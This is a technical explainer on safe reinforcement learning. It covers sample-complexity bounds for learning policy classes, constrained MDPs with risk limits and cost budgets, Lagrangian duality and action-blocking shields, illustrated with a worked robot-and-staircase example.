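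The exponent ℓ can be arbitrarily large if the horizon is long enough, so no fixed polynomial in C(Π), H and 1/ε bounds the number of episodes from above for every class. However, the difference between learning online and learning with a simulator appears only at very fine accuracy. For fixed ℓ, the capacity is polynomial in H, but the number of episodes outgrows every polynomial in H only if ε shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/H. When ℓ = 10 and the capacity is as large as the theorem allows, the online lower bound exceeds the simulator's upper bound only when ε is below about 1/H⁵. An engineer who wants to be within 5% of the best policy for a particular robot therefore learns little from this theorem.

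### Sunflower classes and POPLER

The hard class is difficult to learn because any two of its policies disagree in a great many states, so an episode under one policy carries little information about another. The sunflower condition rules this out. To be a (K, D)-sunflower, a class needs a core of at most K policies and, for each policy π in the class, a set of at most D special states, called "petals". Any stretch of an episode that π can produce must either enter one of π's petals after the stretch begins or be one that a single core policy could also have produced.

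The one-exception class is a sunflower with K = H + 1 and D = 1. Its core contains the default policy and, for each step h, a policy that makes the exception in every state at step h and follows the default otherwise. At H = 20, if the robot picks one of these 21 policies at random for each episode, it has a 1/21 chance of picking one that takes the same actions as any given episode of any policy in the class. Uniformly random actions would match with a chance of about one in a million. The core has to include the default policy because the data would otherwise never show what happens when a policy does not meet its exceptional state.

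POPLER (Policy OPtimization by Learning ε-Reachable States) is an online learning algorithm that uses this structure. It starts by running core policies picked at random. For each policy π, it then uses importance sampling to build a small model whose only states are the start, the end and π's special states. The model records how likely π is to go from one of these states to the next, and how much reward π collects on the way.

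If π reaches an unexplored special state with probability above ε/(6D) under the model, POPLER runs π until it gets there and then switches to a random core policy to collect more data. It repeats this until no such state is left, then computes every policy's value from its small model and returns the best policy. POPLER explores at most on the order of D × C(Π)/ε special states, because each accounts for part of the total reachability, which cannot exceed C(Π). It ignores special states that π rarely reaches, since they can change π's value only slightly.

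Up to logarithms, the number of episodes is at most on the order of

(1/ε² + H D⁶ C(Π)/ε⁴) × K² × log(|Π|/δ).

This is polynomial but large. For the one-exception class with H = 20 and ε = 0.1, POPLER needs about 1.9 billion episodes, leaving out the last logarithmic factor, while uniformly random actions need about 100 million. At H = 40, POPLER needs about 28 billion and random actions about 110 trillion. Both comparisons leave out constants, which could change the value of H at which POPLER starts to need fewer episodes. POPLER's computing time also grows polynomially with |Π|, which is a serious obstacle for large classes even when the number of episodes is acceptable.

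A sunflower structure without a small capacity is not enough either. For example, a class on a binary tree of H steps can have one policy for each path, with each policy taking action 0 everywhere off its path. A single core policy with at most H special states per policy covers this class, but the class has capacity 2^H. It is an open problem whether online learning needs some form of the sunflower condition. Li notes that every example in the thesis is consistent with it.

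### An open question about online learning

Li also asks whether every class with a small capacity is at least "almost learnable" online. The proposed upper bound is on the order of (1/ε)^(O(log C(Π))), times polynomial factors in H, log|Π| and log(1/δ). Since (1/ε)^(log C) equals C^(log(1/ε)), the bound would be quasi-polynomial: polynomial in C(Π) for any fixed accuracy ε, with a degree that rises as ε falls. The lock construction does not rule out this bound.

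An unsigned note, *Question 5.1 on Online Agnostic Policy Learning*, described the question as still open in March 2026. Its definitions, lower bound and sunflower examples match those in Li's thesis. It also claims that a learner needs only polynomially many online episodes for product classes, in which the choices at one time step don't restrict those at another. This result would cover many rules that forbid actions state by state. But the note leaves the proof to a separate supplement, so the claim has weaker support than the published theorems.

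### Help from experts and resets

Because whole episodes can be very uninformative, researchers have recently studied what else a learner could have access to. Li's thesis, which draws on a 2025 paper with Akshay Krishnamurthy and Ayush Sekhari, compares several kinds of additional access.

The learner may have access to an expert who can tell it how much reward would follow from each action if the expert took over afterwards. If the expert's own policy is in Π, the number of samples can be polynomial in H, A and log|Π|, with no dependence on C(Π). If it is not, the learner may need a number of samples at least proportional to C(Π). A safety restriction can easily exclude the expert's policy. On the staircase, an expert who cares only about reward takes the shortcut, so the expert's policy is not in Π_safe. An expert who follows the same safety rule would help more.

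A reset distribution μ can also help the learner. It is a fixed mix of states from which the learner can start an episode. For example, someone might carry the robot to different spots in the house before switching it on. How well μ covers the house matters, and there are two ways to measure it. All-policy concentrability is the highest ratio, over all policies and states, of the probability that the policy reaches the state to the probability that μ gives it. Pushforward concentrability, C_push, applies the same comparison to every single transition, so a value of 8 means that no action in any state makes a next state more than eight times as likely as μ does. A low C_push is the more demanding condition, because it guarantees that all-policy concentrability is low too.

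In the agnostic setting, the learner may need a number of samples exponential in H, even with good pushforward coverage. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) studies what changes if Π contains an optimal policy.

| Coverage by μ | Π may lack an optimal policy | Π contains an optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| All-policy concentrability | Exponential in H | Exponential in H |
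| Pushforward concentrability | Exponential in H | Exponential in √H |

The two entries on the right are the new results. The upper bound behind the second comes from BlockPSDP, a variant of the older algorithm Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP). PSDP learns the last step first and works backwards one step at a time. Under pushforward coverage, its error can grow by a factor of C_push at every step. BlockPSDP divides the episode into B blocks of L steps, so that H = B × L, and learns a whole block at once. Starting from μ, it takes uniformly random actions to the end of the block, then follows the policy it has already learned for the later blocks, and uses importance sampling to compare policies.

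Write η for the error within one block and e_k for the loss from block k onwards. The proof shows that e_k ≤ η + C_push × e_(k+1), so the total loss is at most about B × C_push^(B−1) × η. To bring this below ε, the learner needs η to be about ε/(B × C_push^(B−1)). Importance sampling over L steps costs on the order of A^L/η² episodes per block, which becomes

A^L × C_push^(2(B−1)) × B²/ε².

The first factor grows with the length of the blocks and the second with their number. Choosing B = L = √H balances them and gives an upper bound on the order of (A × C_push)^(2√H) × H^(3/2)/ε² episodes, times a logarithmic factor. With two actions, C_push = 8 and H = 100, the formula with ten blocks gives about 10²²/ε² episodes, compared with 10³⁰/ε² for random actions over the whole episode. In theory this is an improvement by a factor of about 10⁸, but it is still far too many episodes to run on a robot.

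To prove the lower bounds, Li builds locks in which starting partway through does not help. μ supplies decoy states as well as useful ones, and the decoys' rewards cancel out the evidence from the useful states. Every sequence of actions produces the same mix of rewards unless the learner guesses a long sequence exactly, so the learner cannot work out the right actions one by one.

The paper is a preprint dated 11 August 2026. It proves the upper bound in about a page and only sketches the lower bounds, which apply to deterministic algorithms that return a policy in Π. Li states that the results came from GPT 5.6 Pro, with assistance from two colleagues, which makes independent checking of the sketched proofs especially desirable. The upper bound is easier to check, but it depends on the optimal policy being at least as good as the learned one from every state, which may not hold for the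 best policy in an agnostic class.

Li's thesis also shows that a learner that can both start from μ and return to states it has already seen can learn in Block MDPs with a number of samples polynomial in C_push. Block MDPs are environments in which a few hidden situations produce many possible observations, and each observation belongs to only one situation. For example, many different photographs can show the same landing.

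### Improving one policy in small steps

The methods so far compare all the policies in Π, but engineers usually start with one neural network and improve it gradually. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* analyses three algorithms that work this way, under assumptions of convexity and variational gradient dominance. Their sample complexity depends on a measure of the size of Π similar to log|Π|, not on the number of states.

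Conservative Policy Iteration blends a little of a new policy into the old one in each round. Its suboptimality after N rounds contains a term ν²/N, where ν measures how strongly the dominance assumption holds (smaller is better). For Steepest Descent Policy Optimization, a new algorithm, the corresponding term is ν²/N^(2/3). If ν = 5, reducing this term to 0.01 takes about 2,500 rounds with the first method and 125,000 with the second, ignoring constants. But Conservative Policy Iteration must keep the neural network from every round in memory, while Steepest Descent Policy Optimization needs at most two at a time. The third algorithm, Policy Mirror Descent, is already widely used and also needs only two.

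Of the two remaining terms, one depends on the error in the values the learner estimates from its episodes. If that error is 0.0001, the new steepest-descent bound contains its square root, 0.01, whereas an earlier bound for mirror descent contained its fourth root, 0.1. The other term reflects how far the environment departs from the dominance assumption, and running more rounds does not remove it. The paper reports reasonable values for the relevant constants in several standard test environments, but a designer would have to measure them again for a new class of safe policies.

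A class of safe policies is not always convex. If the safety rule forbids certain actions, a blend of two permitted policies never takes a forbidden action, so the class is convex as long as it contains all such blends. A rule that forbids certain outcomes can make the class non-convex. For example, one policy might drive a robot to the top of the stairs but always turn back there, while another would drive over the edge but never goes near the stairs. Neither policy crashes, but if their action probabilities are blended equally in every state, the robot reaches the stairs half the time and drives over the edge in half of those cases.

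### If the learner may run only policies in Π

In the online results above, the learner may run any policy during training. Bennett and colleagues allow their learner to run only policies from the class it is given. Constrained MDPs, which limit expected cost, have separate episode counts.

The lower bounds all remain valid under this stricter rule, because removing options cannot make learning easier. The guarantees for simulators also hold if the simulator is accurate, because the learner runs nothing in the real world. Trying each policy in turn also satisfies the rule, and takes a number of episodes proportional to |Π|. If Π contains only the long way and staying put, the robot never crashes during this search.

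Deterministic environments are another favourable case. Every pair in the trajectory tree is reached by some policy in Π, so the robot can explore the whole tree by running only policies in Π. Whenever a policy would leave the part of the tree already seen, running it reveals at least one new pair. The robot therefore sees the whole tree after at most H × C(Π) episodes, and it repeats these episodes to average out random rewards. The upper bound from the simulator case still holds in full.

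Importance sampling with uniformly random actions generally can't be used under a safety restriction, but it has a safe version when the rule only forbids actions and Π includes every combination of permitted ones. The robot can then pick a policy at random from Π before each episode, which is equivalent to choosing randomly among the permitted actions at each step. The factor A^H shrinks to the number of permitted action sequences. If there are two actions and no episode has more than 8 steps out of 20 where both are permitted, the factor is at most 256, compared with about a million without the restriction.

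POPLER's core policies can be unsafe even when every policy in Π is safe. In the one-exception class, each policy in Π makes the exception in only one state, but a core policy makes it in every state at one time step, and an exception that is safe at one cleared spot may be disastrous elsewhere. POPLER also switches policies in the middle of an episode. Switching is harmless if the safety rule forbids certain actions and every core policy obeys it, but if the rule limits expected cost, the combined episode can exceed the limit. BlockPSDP needs uniformly random actions within a block, and someone has to place the robot in states drawn from μ, which may include the edge of the stairs. The first-order guarantees cover only the value of the returned policy, so the safety of the episodes used to learn it has to be proved separately.

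If the default policy is itself in the one-exception class, the robot can still search the class without running the unsafe core. It first runs the default many times and records how often it visits each state. A policy's exception can change its value by at most the probability of reaching the exceptional state, so the robot can leave out any state it reaches with probability below ε/2. At most 2/ε states per time step remain, which makes at most 400 candidates at H = 20 and ε = 0.1. That is more than the 21 policies in the core, but all of them belong to Π. Testing them all takes on the order of H/ε³ episodes, up to a logarithmic factor, however many states the house has.

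## Defining the safe policies and computing what they cost when the model is known

The episode counts so far apply when the set of safe policies is already defined. That definition affects how much reward the learner loses by being restricted, and anyone who knows the transition probabilities can compute the loss exactly. Three kinds of safety requirement are common: an action rule, a risk limit and a cost budget.

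### An action rule, a risk limit and a cost budget

An action rule marks every action in every state as permitted or forbidden. The safe class is then

Π_safe = {π in Π : π(a | s) = 0 for every forbidden pair (s, a)}.

A risk limit names a set of bad states and a probability λ:

Π_safe = {π in Π : P(an episode under π ever reaches a bad state) ≤ λ}.

A cost budget attaches a cost c(s, a) of at least 0 to each action in each state. Write V_c(π) for the expected total cost of π over an episode, which has the same form as V(π) with costs in place of rewards. Then

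Π_safe = {π in Π : V_c(π) ≤ b}.

A decision process with such a budget is a constrained MDP.

An action rule restricts which actions the robot may attempt, regardless of their outcome. If the only forbidden action is driving forwards beside the stairs, the robot may still turn on the spot there, even though a slipping wheel could carry it over the edge. A risk limit of zero forbids that turn. A risk limit of 0.02 lets the robot drive forwards beside the stairs as long as its risk of falling stays within the limit.

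To compare a risk limit with a cost budget, suppose the owner wants the robot to keep off a white rug, and each step on the rug costs 1. A policy that spends five steps on the rug in 2% of episodes and avoids it in the rest has a risk of 0.02 and an expected cost of 0.10. It meets a risk limit of 0.05 but exceeds a cost budget of 0.05. A cost budget of 2 permits a policy that spends two steps on the rug in every episode, but a risk limit below 1 does not. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) objects to cost budgets because they can tolerate a violation in every run, whereas a self-driving car must not have even one collision.

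A weakness of the risk limit is that the best policy may stop avoiding the rug once the robot has reached it, because further steps there do not raise the probability of having reached it. Under a cost budget, each further step on the rug still adds to the total cost.

The two requirements coincide when a bad state ends the episode. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) study this case in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, where one example is a chemical plant that may explode. They assign a cost of 1 if an episode ends in an error state and 0 otherwise, so the average cost equals the probability of failure. In the route example, a fall down the stairs also ends the episode, so a risk limit λ is the same as a cost budget b = λ.

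### What the robot can check at each step

The robot can check an action rule one step at a time, because which actions the rule permits depends only on the current state. Deleting the forbidden actions leaves an ordinary MDP, which has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory. The designer only has to make sure that every state the robot can reach still has a permitted action. If a narrow ledge has none, the rule must also forbid the actions that may lead there.

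A risk limit requires looking further ahead. Let β(s) be the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from s. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute it from the rule that β(s) = 1 in a bad state and otherwise

β(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′).

If every action on a slippery ledge carries a risk of at least 0.04, an action that leads onto the ledge half the time carries a risk of at least 0.02. The usual calculation sets β to 0 outside the bad states and applies the rule repeatedly, so it approaches the true values from below. Stopping early underestimates the ledge's risk, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use methods that give an upper bound.

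If λ = 0, the risk limit can be enforced using β, by forbidding any action that may lead to a state where β is above 0. If λ is positive, the robot also has to keep track of how much of its allowed risk is left.

Tracking the remaining budget also works for a cost limit that must hold in every episode. Wachi and colleagues show that the robot can subtract each cost from the budget, store the remainder as part of the state and reject any action whose cost exceeds it. They offer a similar conversion for a budget on expected cost, with a threshold for the average cost at each step. But those thresholds depend on the policy itself, so the robot cannot look them up in advance and has no usable one-step check.

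### When the best safe policy needs randomness or memory

Under a risk limit or a cost budget, a randomised policy may earn more than any deterministic one. It usually needs very little randomness. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy, so with a single budget the robot needs to randomise between two actions in at most one state.

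*Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) applies the same theory to allocating treatments to patients, and finds that a policy based on the current state of the trial can do as well as one that uses the full history. Sometimes the environment is random enough that an optimal policy doesn't need to randomize. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) proves that deterministic optimal policies exist in a class of problems where no single next state has positive probability. Roughly speaking, the robot can use the last digits of its measured position instead of tossing a coin.

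A policy can need memory when reward and risk have different discount factors. Suppose that γ = 0.9 for reward, that risk has no discount, and that an action earns 1 extra unit of reward for an added risk of 0.01. At the start of the episode, the action earns 100 units of reward per unit of risk. Ten steps later, it earns only about 35 after discounting. If the robot can earn 50 per unit of risk elsewhere, it should take the action early and refuse it later, even in the same state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore let their policies depend on the past. If neither reward nor cost has a discount, *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* shows that randomised policies without memory are sufficient.

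| | Action rule | Risk limit | Cost budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the robot check it one step at a time? | Yes | Only if λ = 0, or with a stored allowance | Not if it applies to the average |
| Can randomness raise the best safe value? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can memory raise it? | No | Yes, if the robot carries on after a failure or the discount factors differ | Yes, if the discount factors differ |

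The table treats the time step as part of the state whenever the horizon is fixed.

### The linear programme

With a known model, a computer can find the best safe policy without trying policies one by one. The method works with visit frequencies instead of action probabilities. Let ρₕ(s, a) be the probability that the robot is in state s at step h and takes action a there. The programme is

maximise Σ ρₕ(s, a) r(s, a)

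subject to Σ ρₕ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ b,

where both sums run over all steps, states and actions. The frequencies must also be possible in the real environment. None can be negative, the frequencies at step 1 must match the starting distribution, and at every later step

Σₐ ρₕ₊₁(s′, a) = Σ ρₕ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a),

where the sum on the right runs over states and actions. In words, the robot is in s′ exactly as often as its earlier moves lead there. Every line of the programme is linear in the frequencies, so standard software can solve it. To recover the policy, divide each frequency by the total for its state: π(a | s) at step h is ρₕ(s, a) / Σ ρₕ(s, a′), where the sum runs over all actions a′. In a state that the policy never visits, any permitted action will do.

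With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the programme has 800 frequencies, 200 equations and one budget. The same problem has about 10¹²⁰ deterministic policies if the choice of action can depend on the step. However, the programme becomes too large when the state is a camera image, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give this poor scaling as a reason to look for other methods.

Averaging the visit frequencies of two policies gives the frequencies of a robot that tosses a coin before each episode and follows one policy throughout. This is safer than averaging their action probabilities, which could cause a fall in the earlier example, where one policy turned back at the top of the stairs and the other never went near them. Only the first policy ever visits the top of the stairs, so the policy recovered from the averaged frequencies always turns back there.

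The programme searches all policies. If Π is restricted by something other than an action rule, the programme may return a policy outside Π, and its value is only an upper bound on B_safe.

### Reward against risk at the staircase

In the route example, the programme has only four variables, which are the probabilities of picking each route at the start of an episode: w₁ for the shortcut, w₂ for the corridor edge, w₃ for the long way and w₄ for staying put. It maximises 10w₁ + 8w₂ + 5w₃, subject to 0.10w₁ + 0.02w₂ ≤ λ and the probabilities adding up to 1.

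At λ = 0.01, the robot should take the corridor edge in half of its episodes and the long way in the other half. Its risk is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 and its value is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5. Mixing the long way with the shortcut gives a value of only 5.5, because the risk reaches the limit when the robot takes the shortcut in just 10% of episodes.

| Risk limit λ | Best mix of routes | Best safe value | Safety cost | Best value without mixing |
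|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Long way | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 50% long way, 50% corridor edge | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.02 | Corridor edge | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 62.5% corridor edge, 37.5% shortcut | 8.75 | 1.25 | 8 |
| 0.10 | Shortcut | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Between these limits, the best safe value rises linearly, by 150 units of reward per unit of probability up to a limit of 0.02 and by 25 from there to 0.10. Over many episodes, the owner gains 150 patches of clean floor for each extra crash while the limit is below 0.02, and 25 for each extra crash above it. Raising the limit from 0 to 0.02 recovers 3 of the 5 units of safety cost, and recovering the other 2 takes four times as much additional risk.

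### The multiplier as the price of safety

The slope of this curve is also the multiplier in the Lagrangian, which replaces the budget with a charge:

L(π, μ) = V(π) + μ(b − V_c(π)), with μ ≥ 0.

L(π, μ) subtracts μ from a policy's value for each unit of cost above the budget and adds μ for each unit below it. For a given μ ≥ 0, let d(μ) be the highest value of L(π, μ) over all π in Π. A safe policy has V_c(π) ≤ b, so the added term μ(b − V_c(π)) is zero or positive and V(π) ≤ L(π, μ) ≤ d(μ). Therefore d(μ) is an upper bound on the best safe value.

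At b = 0.01, the four routes give the following values of L.

| μ | Shortcut | Corridor edge | Long way | Stay put | Upper bound d(μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 150 | −3.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 200 | −8 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 7 |

Mixing routes does not change the upper bound, which is 6.5 at μ = 150. The half-and-half mix is safe and earns exactly 6.5, so no safe policy in Π can earn more.

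Even a poorly chosen multiplier can help to estimate the safety cost. At μ = 100, the bound is 7, so the safety cost is at least 10 − 7 = 3. The long way is safe and earns 5, so the safety cost is at most 10 − 5 = 5. The true value is 3.5. The lower estimate is reliable only if d(μ) is the true maximum of the charged reward. If a learner finds only a fairly good policy for that reward, its figure for d(μ) will be too low and may not be an upper bound.

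The best multiplier is the rate at which the achievable reward changes for small changes in the limit. At a limit of 0.01, an increase of 0.001 adds 0.15 units of reward per episode. Extending the same rate to a limit of 0.05 would predict a value of 12.5, whereas the true value is 8.75. At a limit of exactly 0.02, lowering the limit loses reward at a rate of 150, while raising it gains reward at a rate of 25. Every multiplier between 25 and 150 gives the same upper bound of 8 there.

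The slopes of 25 and 150 equal the crash penalties, found earlier, at which the best single route changes. No fixed penalty makes the half-and-half mix score higher than every alternative. Even at a penalty of exactly 150, it only ties with the corridor edge, the long way and every other mix of the two.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) analyses an algorithm that adjusts the multiplier μ in rounds. In each round, a learner finds the best policy for the current μ. The algorithm then changes μ by a step size η times the cost minus the budget b, but never lets it fall below zero. With η = 1,000, b = 0.01 and μ starting at 0, the learner first chooses the shortcut, which exceeds the budget by 0.09, so μ rises to 90. The corridor edge is now best, and μ rises by 10 in each round until it passes 150. From then on, the learner alternates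 between the long way and the corridor edge. The best safe policy chooses between these two routes with equal probability.

### Why randomisation closes the duality gap

The dual value is the lowest value of d(μ) over all multipliers, and the duality gap is the dual value minus the best safe value. If the robot must follow a single fixed route, the best safe value at a limit of 0.01 is 5 but the dual value is still 6.5, so the gap is 1.5. Allowing the robot to mix routes reduces the gap to zero.

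Beyond the staircase example, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero for general randomised policies if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with a margin. The second assumption is Slater's condition, and the size of the margin also affects how many episodes a learner needs when the model is unknown. Altman had already shown that the corresponding linear programmes have no duality gap under appropriate conditions.

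The result is not obvious, because value is not a concave function of the action probabilities. The proof considers the best safe value as a function of the limit. Value and cost are both linear in the visit frequencies, so averaging the frequencies of the best policies for two limits gives a policy that meets the average limit and achieves the average value. The best policy for the average limit does at least as well. The best safe value is therefore a concave function of the limit, and a straight line can touch its graph from above at any limit for which some policy has a strictly lower cost. Using the slope of that line as the multiplier leaves no duality gap.

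Slater's condition fails when the limit is exactly 0, because no policy has a negative risk. The staircase still has no duality gap at that limit, because every multiplier of 150 or more gives an upper bound of 5.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the zero gap that a constrained problem is no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. The tie at μ = 150 limits this conclusion, because the right multiplier gives the best value but not necessarily a policy that reaches it safely.

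The result also depends on a known model. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range and the policy must meet its limit in the worst case. The gap is positive unless the two ends of the range coincide. When the model is known, a single memoryless policy can reproduce the visit frequencies of any mix of policies, but when it is uncertain, the policy that does this can differ from one possible model to another.

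### What a neural network adds to the gap

A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly. Suppose that for any policy there is some setting of the network's weights whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in every state. If no reward or cost exceeds 1, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues show that the dual value for the network is at most

(1 + μ_ε) × ε/(1 − γ)

below the best safe value over all policies, for a single budget. Here μ_ε is the price of safety under a budget that is tighter by ε/(1 − γ). The tighter budget leaves room for the approximation error. The network copies the best policy for that budget, so it still meets the real one even if the copy costs slightly more than the original.

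For example, take a discounted problem with γ = 0.9, a budget of 0.01 and a Lagrange multiplier of 150. If ε = 0.0001, the budget tightens by 0.001 and the bound is about 0.15. If ε = 0.01, the budget would have to tighten by 0.1, which is ten times its size. No policy can meet such a budget, so the multiplier is infinite and the bound is useless. A network that seems accurate can therefore be too coarse for a strict safety limit.

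The paper also warns that many networks used in practice output only an average action and perhaps a spread around it. A robot steered by such a network cannot choose evenly between two separate directions, because most of its choices would fall between them.

In the paper's experiment, an agent must cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The unsafe bridge is on the shorter path, and the agent must avoid it with 99% probability. When the researchers solved for the best path exactly in each round, the gap almost vanished. With a single approximate improvement per round, it shrank more slowly. They then merged neighbouring states, so that the agent had to act the same way throughout each merged area. The gap grew with the size of these areas, and when they were very large the agent could not learn a successful policy. In the successful runs, the agent ended up using the safe bridge, although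 under the exact optimum it would still cross the unsafe one in 1% of episodes.

### Turning a cost budget into a guarantee of staying safe

Many algorithms accept only a cost budget, even when the designer wants to limit the probability of ever reaching a bad state. The conversion rests on a simple inequality. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, so

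P(ever in a bad state) ≤ expected number of steps in bad states.

A budget of λ on the expected number of bad steps therefore guarantees a risk of at most λ. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, state the condition in terms of the average fraction of bad steps. For an episode with N steps, this fraction must be at most λ/N, not just λ. If N = 10 and λ = 0.05, the limit is 0.005. A fraction of 0.05 would allow half a bad step per episode on average, so half of all episodes could contain one.

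For tasks without a fixed end, their guarantee covers only a chosen number of steps T. Discounting gives later bad steps less weight, so the budget must be as small as γᵀλ. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.05, staying safe for 100 steps requires a discounted budget of about 0.018. For 1,000 steps, the budget is about 0.000002, which may be too small for any policy to meet.

The conversion can exclude policies that meet the original risk limit. Suppose the route across the rug earns 8 but puts the agent on the rug for five steps in 2% of episodes. The only other route is safe and earns 5. A risk limit of 0.05 permits the rug route in every episode. The converted budget of 0.05 permits it in only half of them, because its expected number of bad steps is 0.10. The best value therefore falls from 8 to 6.5.

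Chen, Subramanian and Paternain bound this loss for policies that can represent any choice of action. Their bound is μλ(N − 1), where μ is the extra reward per additional expected bad step allowed by the converted budget. In the rug example, μ = 3/0.10 = 30 and N = 10, so the bound is 13.5, while the true loss is 1.5 and an episode can earn at most 10. The bound becomes useful when λ is very small and μ is small. At λ = 0, the two requirements are the same and no reward is lost.

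Counting only the first bad step avoids the loss entirely. Geibel and Wysotzki's construction does this when a bad state ends the episode. If the robot continues after a bad state, the designer can add one bit to the state to record whether the robot has already been on the rug.

### What an average guarantee means for a single run

The mix that earns 6.5 meets its risk limit of 0.01 only on average, like the random choice between a candidate and a known safe policy described earlier. About 100 of every 10,000 episodes end in a crash, all of them on the corridor edge, where the risk is twice the limit.

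The timing of the coin toss also matters. If each robot in a large fleet tosses a coin before every episode, every household faces a risk of 0.01 per episode. If the manufacturer instead tosses once per robot at the factory, half of the households face a risk of 0.02 in every episode and the rest face none, although the average over the fleet is still 0.01.

A similar problem can arise even when the robot does not randomise. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a rover that can drive through tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks costs 10. The limit on expected cost is 5. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If it indicates rocks, the expected cost of tunnel A is 8, but the optimal policy still enters. If it indicates clear ground,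 the expected cost is 2. The two readings are equally likely, so the average is 5 and the policy meets the limit.

Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". In their simplified version of the example, the optimal policy is deterministic, so banning randomisation would not prevent it. The rover would also change its plan if it replanned after a bad reading, because tunnel A would then exceed the limit. A plan that looks optimal at the start can therefore do worse than expected if the rover replans.

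Their remedy is to apply the limit again after every observation and action. The cost expected up to that point plus the cost expected from there on must never exceed the original limit. Some deterministic policy is always optimal under this rule, if at least one policy can meet it. In their tests, rewards were competitive with those of the ordinary formulation. In the staircase example, however, the rule removes the benefit of mixing at a limit of 0.01. Once the robot commits to the corridor edge, its expected risk is 0.02, so it must take the long way every time and earns 5 instead of 6.5.

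## Enforcing safety by blocking actions

The linear programme finds the best safe policy in one calculation, but a reinforcement learner starts with poor policies and improves them gradually. A shield keeps the learner safe in the meantime by checking each action it proposes and replacing any that fail the check with a safer one. The learner can use any standard algorithm and treat the shield as part of the environment. The loss in reward depends on how many safe policies the shield blocks along with the unsafe ones.

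### Building a shield

The simplest shield starts from β(s), the lowest achievable risk of reaching a bad state from s. For each action, a computer then calculates

q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′),

which is the lowest risk the robot can still achieve after taking action a. The shield permits the action only if q(s, a) = β(s), meaning that the action does not raise the lowest achievable risk. Driving towards the slippery ledge described earlier has q = 0.02, while turning away has q = 0, so the shield permits only turning away.

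Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields of this kind in 2018. Some shields replace a forbidden action after the learner proposes it, while others give the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from. Calculating β does not involve the reward, so an engineer can reuse the shield for a different task in the same house. The safety model can also leave out details that do not affect safety. For a version of Pacman, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues modelled the player and the ghost but ignored the coins, and the safety model still had more than 100,000 states.

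### With a risk limit of zero, the shield costs nothing extra

If the rule is that the robot must never reach a bad state, this shield excludes no safe policy. A blocked action has some chance of leading to a state where β is above 0, and from there every policy has some chance of reaching a bad state. Any policy that sometimes takes a blocked action therefore breaks the rule. Conversely, a robot that takes only permitted actions is safe, because it never leaves the states where β is 0, and none of those states is bad.

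The best value achievable with the shield is therefore B_safe, as long as Π contains all policies. At the staircase, the robot can still take the long way, so the shield does not increase the loss in reward from requiring safety, which remains 5. The engineer does not need exact probabilities, because whether β is zero depends only on which transitions are possible.

The same shield gives up reward unnecessarily when the owner tolerates some risk. With a limit of 0.02, the corridor edge is safe and worth 8, but the shield still blocks it because the long way has a lower risk. The robot therefore earns 5, losing 3 in addition to the safety cost of 2. In the four-part split, this extra loss fits best under certification cost, because the corridor edge meets the requirement and only the shield's checking method excludes it.

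### Why no shield can allow every safe policy

A better shield can reduce this loss, but a perfect shield does not always exist. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a decision process in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and let every safe policy run unchanged.

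Their example for a limit of 0.5 can be restated with a robot and two landings. The robot starts each episode on the left or right landing with equal probability. On either landing, it can turn back safely or drive on and certainly fall. A policy that drives on at only one landing, left or right, has a risk of 0.5, which meets the limit. A policy that drives on at both landings falls in every episode, so its risk is 1, which exceeds the limit.

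Suppose the robot is on the left landing and proposes to drive on. If the shield blocks this, it interferes with the safe policy that drives on only at the left. If the shield permits it, it must block driving on at the right landing, because otherwise the policy that drives on at both, and so always falls, would get through. That block interferes with the safe policy that drives on only at the right. The problem arises because the shield observes only one landing per episode, while the risk depends on what the robot would do at both.

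Suppose that driving on earns 4 at the left landing and 2 at the right, while turning back earns 0. The best safe policy drives on only at the left and earns 2 per episode on average. A shield that permits driving on only at the left allows this policy, so the theorem does not imply any loss of reward. But an engineer who has to build the shield before anyone knows the rewards may permit driving on only at the right. The best policy that shield allows earns 1 per episode on average.

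### Four ways to tolerate some risk

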